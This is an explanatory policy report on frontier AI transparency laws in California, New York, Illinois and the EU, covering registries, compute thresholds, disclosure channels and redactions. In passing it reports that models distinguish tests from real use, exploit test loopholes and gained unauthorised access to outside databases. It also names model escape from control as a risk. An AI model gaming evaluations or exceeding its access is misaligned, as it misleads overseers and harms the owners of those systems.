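# Transparency rules for frontier AI: model registries, confidential disclosure to regulators and aggregated public reports

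## What frontier AI transparency rules are for and how they arose

Frontier AI transparency rules are laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to tell governments, and in part the public, about their models and how they manage the dangers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such laws since 2024. California's and the EU's already apply to companies, while New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The four laws mostly require developers to disclose information, and none makes them wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

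### What a frontier model is and who can see inside it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. "General-purpose" means one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, answering chemistry questions and summarising contracts. The American state laws cover only general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

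A developer builds such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and other data while software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular tasks and kinds of behaviour, for instance by rewarding good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, including from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A record that was accurate at the end of pretraining can therefore be out of date a few months later.

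Next, the developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, run capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, such as finding software flaws or helping with laboratory work. The developer then releases the model, either as a service that runs on the developer's own computers or as a set of weights that anyone can download. But a company can use a model internally well before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

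Outsiders see a frontier model only after its release. A customer can try out the released model but cannot inspect its training data, read the test results that worried the developer, or find out whether the company is already running a stronger model internally. Regulators are not much better placed. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they cannot independently determine what internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them.

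Voluntary disclosure has only partly filled the gap. Rishi Bommasani, whose Stanford University group scores AI companies on transparency, told the news outlet CalMatters in late 2025 that only three of the 13 companies in the group's latest study regularly reported incidents. Average transparency scores had fallen over the previous year.

Developers can also misjudge their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Disclosures required by law would repeat such mistakes, because they rely on what the developer knows.

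### Three channels and the people at the other end

Information can leave the company by three routes. The first is a registry, a central record in which a public body keeps a fixed set of facts about each developer or model. The second is confidential disclosure, in which the company gives information to a regulator that is not allowed to make it public. The third is public reports, which come from both developers and regulators. Developers publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a transparency report on each new model. Regulators publish aggregated reports, which combine information from several developers so that none can be identified.

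The state laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Critics told CalMatters that this leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination. The definition does omit them, so the state frameworks and risk summaries will give governments little evidence on those subjects.

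The audiences want different things:

- The public needs to know who is building these models, what dangers the builders have found and what they have promised to do about them. That information has to be intelligible and has to carry a company's name.
- Regulators need more detail than a company would willingly print, including on models it has not released, and they need a person to call when something goes wrong.
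- Customers need to know what a model is for, what restrictions apply to its use, and whether its supplier is complying with the law.
- Other governments need much of what the first regulator has, since the same model is on sale in their territory. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

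Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly proposed sorting information by recipient in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which predates all the state laws. Only governments would receive details of training and deployment, while findings about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to rival developers that contribute their own reports. They concede that the two categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave as intended is a safety measure, but it also improves the product, so a company would not want its rivals to read about it.

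### What disclosure is meant to achieve

Transparency is better treated as a means to four ends, though supporters of these rules tend to speak of it as one good thing. A rule that serves one end may do nothing for another.

One purpose of transparency rules is to give policymakers evidence. Legislators need information about a technology to write sensible rules for it. Kolt and colleagues give the example of early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models. The information should be comparable between companies and over time, but it does not need to arrive quickly and often does not need to name anyone.

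If a developer finds that a model has a new capability in hacking or biology, a prompt report lets government specialists propose further tests or precautions while these can still make a difference. California's legislature gave this reason in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) for requiring reports of critical safety incidents, which are serious events defined in the statute. It wrote in the bill's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), that timely reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

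Enforcement depends on having a precise statement from a named company. SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can therefore sue over a safety policy that was once a voluntary promise. A drawback is that companies facing penalties for breaking their promises have a reason to promise less.

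The last purpose is public accountability. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly made the democratic case for it in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. They argued that executives who answer only to shareholders should not be the only people able to see a technology that will reshape society. Kolt and colleagues add the practical argument that outside scrutiny gives less cautious developers a reason to invest in safety. Both arguments require information to reach people outside the company. A confidential filing may help a regulator a great deal, but it doesn't help voters judge the company or the regulator.

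### Acting too early or too late

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on how to implement California's law, gives the fullest recent explanation of why governments might require disclosure instead of, say, fixed safety standards. It describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts prematurely risks locking in policies that do not work, but one that waits for firm evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm in the meantime.

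Disclosure rules are meant to ease the dilemma by producing the missing evidence. The state trusts the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims. Legislators will have evidence to work from if the risks turn out to be large, and if they turn out to be small, the main burden will have been paperwork.

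This is a reasonable bet, though it has two weak points. Under SB 53 each large developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capability, so the evidence may be hard to compare. The evidence will also arrive slowly. California's first aggregated report on incidents is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Meanwhile, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call the law a first step, and want California to build up its capacity for independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

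Of these writers, Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the regulated companies, and Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

### From a registry proposal to four laws

In their July 2023 commentary, published four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield and colleagues proposed that governments set up national registries for models near or slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would have to tell the registry, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so that customers would ask suppliers for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues compared the scheme with the registration of securities brokers and of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

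They expected most registrants to be harmless. The scheme was useful partly because it would expose those who did not register, who would then merit a closer look. This works best for models on the market, where customers can help enforce the scheme by asking whether a model is registered. A company that keeps a model for its own use has no customers to ask, and internal use matters far more now than it did in 2023.

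No national registry followed, but in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the US government on their training of powerful models, who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to Kolt and colleagues, the requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but all three state laws now use the 10^26 figure.

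Meanwhile, in 2024, California's legislature had passed a stronger measure, SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated frontier models to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of scholars, with Cuéllar among its leaders, to propose an alternative. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), gave the "trust but verify" approach its name. Swift (2025), in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*, highlighted the report's finding of "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development and its call for independent assessment of models' potential harms. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was intended to turn the report's recommendations into law. A California State Assembly committee analysis described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29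 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, and credited California's law as its basis. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes how the amendments adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds but kept a much shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents.

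New York also has a register of developers, which California lacks. The statute, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The register therefore lists companies, and it holds much less information than the record of models that Hadfield and colleagues had in mind. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

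Illinois came third, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the first state to require independent safety audits. The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies New York's register almost word for word. Developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later.

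Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), think the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states anyway. That standard may not last, because a draft federal bill described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* would override state AI laws. The bill would also let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models.

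The European Union developed its rules separately. The draft AI Act would have required developers to register details of foundation models in a public database, and Hadfield and colleagues objected that some commercial details deserved protection. The final Act, in force since August 2024, dropped that requirement. Developers of general-purpose models must instead publish a summary of their training data, give usable information to companies that build on their models, and keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's counterpart to frontier models, have additional obligations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025.

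### The laws in place in December 2026

| Law | Who receives information | Who is covered | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2027 |
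| Illinois, SB 315 | The public; the state emergency management agency; the attorney general | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | The AI Office; companies that build on the model; the public, in part | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones; Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

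## Deciding which developers and models must register

A government setting up a register of frontier AI has to decide whether to list companies or models, how to tell which ones matter, and how early the duty to register begins. New York lists companies, while the EU lists models. Both rely heavily on the amount of computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to calculate but increasingly poor at identifying dangerous models.

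### A company, a model or a family of models

New York's list of companies is easy to maintain because few can afford to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer renews its statement every two years and files again if the details change, but it need not file again when it starts work on a new model.

In the EU, a "provider" (roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the European Commission of each model that reaches the threshold for systemic risk. *Article 52* of the AI Act, which sets out this procedure, also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. California has no register and uses its thresholds only to decide who must publish documents and report to the state.

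A model registry needs a rule for telling a new model from a new version of an old one, because developers often fine-tune, combine or shrink existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. In effect, the EU registers families of versions, and the provider must keep each family's documentation up to date.

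The states give developers more discretion. A developer must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, and a large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. The EU's rule is clearer, but it lets one entry cover versions that post-training has made very different. The states' rule would require a new report for such a change if the developer considered it substantial.

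### The thresholds

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same definitions. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well.

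A developer qualifies as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it, so a small laboratory inside a high-revenue group counts as large.

The EU has two thresholds, both lower. The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk.

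A provider can contest that presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. Its obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The state laws include no comparable power to cover models that needed less computing.

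The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but uses it because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. Developers can estimate that number before training begins, whereas they can evaluate capabilities only once the model exists.

### Working out a model's training compute

For many language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

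Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. The 6 comes from the operations performed per parameter on each token, about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. The Commission gives the rule for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those the calculation counts only these active parameters.

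Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

Pretraining alone leaves this model just below the state threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.16 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in California and New York. That total is also more than eleven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

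A developer can check the figure against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, Nvidia H100 chips run at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 25,000 of them would take about three months to perform 10^26 operations.

The total also depends on what the developer counts. The Commission includes computing used to generate private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), even for samples the developer threw away. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments whose results the developer discarded, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. It accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. With that margin, a reported total of 9.6 × 10^25 could represent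 anything from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, a range that includes the states' threshold of 10^26. The state laws specify no margin or method and do not mention synthetic data, so a developer close to the threshold might be able to stay below it by choosing a favourable way of counting.

If another company downloads the pretrained model and does the reinforcement learning itself, the combined compute still makes the result a frontier model. But the state laws define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10^26 operations. Read literally, the definitions mean that the model has no frontier developer. Under the EU's rules, according to Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues in *EU’s General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself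 only if it uses at least a third of the original compute. Here that threshold would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations, which the second company would not reach.

### What the developer owes at $400 million and at $600 million

If one company trains an entire model and releases it in 2027, the company's duties depend on its and its affiliates' combined revenue in 2026.

| Duty in California and New York | $400 million | $600 million |
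|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about the model at release, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
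| Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York only) | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties under these laws | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one |

Both laws require smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents but exempt them from most of the other paperwork, and their civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. In California, however, employees can sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them for whistleblowing. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that California has no such exemption.

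The $500 million threshold was a political compromise. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, which would have classed both developers in the example as large. The California State Assembly analysis lists the increase among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

### How well compute tracks danger

Training compute is a weaker indicator of a model's abilities than it was when legislators first proposed these thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the standard view then was that pretraining would take about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20%. Including reinforcement learning in the total, as the state laws do, accounts for that change but not for three others.

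In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one so that it acquires similar abilities at much lower cost. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The final version has no such clause. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model towards the smaller one's total. If a developer distils its own model, regulators already know the company from its larger model. But a company that distils a rival's model may never have trained anything above the threshold, in which case the states would have no reason to know about it.

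Every threshold also leaves out the computing used to run a model. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks when given more time. How capable the same weights are can therefore depend on how much computing the user pays for. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel on parts of a task. Each model might fall well below 10^26 operations, but it would be rash to assume that together they are less dangerous than one large model.

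Finally, developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, although it probably used less than 10^26 operations. If better methods halved the compute that the model in the example needed, the next company to reach its level would use 5.8 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under the state laws.

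A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will train models above a threshold that once covered only frontier models, and regulators with small staffs will have to read their filings. Raising the threshold would reduce that work but exempt more of the efficient models.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. It can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

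The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation but has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's plans for the year. In late July, the official text of the Act still set the threshold at 10^25.

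Compute is still useful despite these problems. Even critics such as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that no one has found a better technical property of models to replace it. It works tolerably well for deciding which developers should answer questions, but much less well for deciding which models are safe to ignore.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the size of a company's AI effort should trigger regulation. Their illustrative rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems and note that this group changes much more slowly than the models do. Legislators would therefore have to update the threshold less often.

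Advocates of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare the developers with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a whole because a failure elsewhere in the bank can make its products risky overnight. Some risks at an AI company are similarly unconnected with any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, for example, or a new employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's AI.

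Company-based coverage would also make it less important to settle what counts as a new model. A covered developer could report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in any version or combination of models, and separately before a major decision. A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but this would be hard to hide with so few firms involved, and banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one.

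The more serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves, is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies outside the group. If a firm with 30 employees can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a rule for billion-dollar developers will not cover it. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the remaining companies. California's legislature acknowledged the same gap in the findings of SB 53, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

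A compute threshold without a revenue test would cover only those of these firms that use a great deal of computing. A trigger based on capability would cover the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would subject them to regulation. This is a strong argument against relying on developers' own findings, but a weaker one against the EU's power of designation, which the Commission can use without waiting for the provider to come forward.

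The state laws are a hybrid. They cover only companies with a frontier model, and most of the duties apply only to those that also have high revenue. Revenue is a questionable choice for the second test, because a startup could raise $3 billion and spend it on training before it had any customers. That startup would easily meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, but it would not be a large frontier developer under the state laws and would not have to register in New York. A test that a company could meet through either revenue or spending would close that gap without burdening small firms.

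### Start of training, first internal use or release

The EU's duty to notify begins earliest. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total before the main pretraining run begins. In the notice, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it was calculated. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its computing use in case the total rises.

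In New York, as in California, a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough computing to pass the threshold. The developer in the example is therefore covered from the first day of pretraining, even though its model will not pass 10^26 operations until reinforcement learning. If the developer is also large and trains the model in New York, it must register before pretraining begins. If a company trains a model entirely elsewhere, the act does not apply to that model until it is deployed or operating in New York.

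The duty to publish a transparency report begins only when a company deploys a model, which both state laws define as making it available to a third party. Lending the model to outside evaluators or using it inside the company does not count. Suppose the developer in the example finishes training in March, has the model write code and run experiments for its own researchers all summer, and releases it in October. The public would learn about the model in October. If the company is large, the state should receive a confidential summary of any assessment of internal-use risks before October. If the company is smaller, with revenue of $400 million, the state would receive no information before the release unless there was a critical safety incident.

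Rules that begin at release don't cover the months before release, when a model may be helping to build its successor or someone might steal its weights. They also don't cover models that developers never release. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to make money on the financial markets.

The EU has not settled whether its AI Act covers models that companies use only in-house. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

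An early notice contains little more than a plan, because before training a developer can forecast what its model will be able to do but cannot test it. It would probably be best to require a short notice at the start of training and a fuller entry at first substantial internal use, when the developer can evaluate the model and the model can first do harm. Legislators would need to define "substantial" so that a quick test of a half-trained model did not count. The state laws require large developers to explain how they review risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but they do not define that phrase.

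### How many models and developers are covered

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so most counts depend on outside estimates. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put more than 30 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold in May 2026. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions had given Epoch's figure as 12 "notable" models. Both reports are secondhand, and the difference is too large to be one month's growth, so they probably count different things. The number has very likely risen since May, because Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

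There are fewer estimates for the states' 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten American firms is the closest guide to the number of developers, but it dates from mid-2025, leaves out foreign companies and is not based on a count of models. The registers should provide better numbers. New York must publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed, and the Commission must keep its list of models with systemic risk up to date. Neither list will include a startup that has a frontier model but little revenue and no product on the European market.

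## Deciding what to publish, what to tell regulators and what to withhold

After a government chooses which developers to cover, it must decide what they should tell the public, what only a regulator should see, and what can stay inside the company. It is better to make these decisions for individual facts than for whole documents, because a document such as a report on a model's hacking tests contains some facts that are safe to publish along with a few that almost nobody should see.

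### Four questions to ask about each fact

1. Who could act on it? Customers, researchers and voters cannot use what sits in a confidential file. But if only a government laboratory could do anything with a fact, publishing it gains little.
2. What harm or commercial loss could its release cause?
3. Would a summary do? Readers often need only the conclusion and a reason to believe it, while the danger or the commercial value lies in the details.
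4. Does its sensitivity fade? If so, the developer can withhold it now and publish it on a fixed date, or after an event such as the repair of a software flaw.

Security and commercial secrecy need to be considered separately. If a rival learns a training method, the developer loses money, and telling only the regulator largely prevents that. If a terrorist learns how to get a model's help with a pathogen, people outside the company suffer and nobody can undo the harm. Every copy of that information adds some risk, including the regulator's. A commercial objection is therefore usually a reason to tell the regulator instead of the public, whereas a security objection may be a reason to tell very few people. Legislators can also decide that the public's interest in a fact outweighs a company's profits.

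Calling something a trade secret does little to settle whether a company should disclose it. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that almost any information can qualify if a company keeps it secret and it is valuable for that reason. His examples include computing power, architecture, training data and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability could qualify.

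### Applying the questions to six items

The table gives a reasonable default for each item. Some of these defaults go further than current law, and an unusual model might justify a different choice.

| Item | Tell the public | Tell the regulator in confidence | Keep in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A range, at release | The figure and the method of calculation | Detailed hardware logs, unless the regulator asks |
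| Architecture | The general type | Details that bear on a particular safety question | Everything else |
| Sources of training data | Main sources, kinds of data and dates | A fuller list of datasets | Methods of filtering and mixing data |
| Biological and cyber tests | Results against the developer's own thresholds, and who ran the tests | Methods, detailed scores and failures | Working attacks and hazardous recipes, unless government specialists need them |
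| Security measures | The standard followed and whether outsiders tested it | Serious weaknesses and the plan to fix them | Network maps, access codes and similar details |
| Unreleased capabilities | A warning, if people could act on it | Prompt notice of any major new danger | Product plans |

The best reason to publish a model's training compute is that it decides which laws apply to the model, and outsiders can usually only estimate it. Developers can fairly object that a rival who knows a model's compute and performance can work out how efficient their methods are. Publishing a range would meet most of this concern. If the developer of the model with 1.16 × 10^26 operations published "between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26", anyone could see that the model was above the state threshold, but a rival would know its compute only to within a factor of two. The exact figure becomes less useful to rivals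 as methods improve, so the developer could publish it a year or two later.

Publishing a model's architecture, meaning the design of its network, might help independent researchers find faults the developer missed. But rivals are best placed to use a full description, which would give them something close to instructions for building the model. Regulators seldom need that much detail. An exception would be a design that did most of its reasoning in a form humans cannot read, which would make the model harder to monitor. The developer should tell the regulator about such a design, and could describe it to the public in general terms without the engineering details.

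Copyright holders, researchers and people whose personal information a company has collected could all use information about where training data came from. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, a group of AI researchers told the court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", in which a model has already seen the questions used to test it. They argued that nobody can reliably assess these problems from a model's outputs alone. But choosing and combining data is one of the main ways developers gain an advantage over competitors, and a list of sources might show attackers where to plant harmful text. Neither objection rules out naming the main sources. A developer's fear that such a list will invite copyright suits is a poor reason for the law to protect the secrecy of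 its sources.

Security matters most for test results on biology and hacking. If these are withheld, the public has only the developer's word that a model is safe, but too much detail might show readers which requests get past the safeguards or which steps in a dangerous procedure the model can supply. A summary can report the result, how it compares with human experts and whether the safeguards were on, while leaving out the dangerous steps. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

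Delayed publication suits many cyber test results but few biological ones. A software exploit loses most of its danger once users have installed the patch, while a recipe for a pathogen may work for decades.

People who care about security disagree about whether developers should publish their security measures. Cryptographers have long held that a good system should stay safe even when an attacker knows how it works, and that secrecy often hides bad design. This is a strong argument for publishing general practices, but a weaker one for publishing details of a particular company's network, which always has some unrepaired faults that a thief could exploit. Both state laws require large developers to describe publicly how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but allow redactions.

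Unreleased capabilities are the hardest of the six. The public has a real interest in knowing that a company is using a model far stronger than any it sells, particularly if that model is helping to build its successor. But rivals and hostile governments might learn from an announcement what to look for before anyone has prepared a defence. The New York State Legislature requires large developers to give the state a confidential summary of internal-use risks every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule. This is a sensible default, but it sets no date for telling anyone else.

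### What companies publish voluntarily

Developers do not already volunteer the facts in the table's "Tell the public" column, so there is a case for compelling them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of the Stanford-led scoring of AI companies, is the best evidence of this. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators of openness it satisfies. For the first edition, in 2023, researchers collected public information on 10 companies, scored it and let the companies contest the result. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did so, sometimes disclosing facts they had never published before.

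The average score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, finished in the middle. The index's researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

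The fall from 58 to 40 somewhat exaggerates the change, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and included companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe. Still, IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM mostly sells fairly small models to other businesses and may have less to lose. Data and compute were among the subjects on which companies were most secretive, but a summary of each would satisfy most readers.

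### Redactions in California and New York

Both states let a developer black out parts of the documents it must publish, and they use the same wording. A redaction must be necessary for one of these purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with any federal or state law.

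The developer must describe the "character and justification" of what it removed, as far as the reason for the removal allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. A compliant note might read: "We removed two paragraphs describing how the model performed on virus-design tasks, to protect public safety." A reader would learn that the tests took place and why the details are missing. If the note gave only "trade secrets" as the reason, the reader would learn very little. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the explanation.

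Keeping the full document lets an investigator or court compare it with the published version later, but neither state's redaction clause provides for routine comparison. Earlier drafts of New York's law allowed the attorney general and the state's homeland security division to request the full text, as Hattingh described in September 2025. The final act's redaction clause omits that right, so officials who doubted a redaction would have to rely on their general investigative powers.

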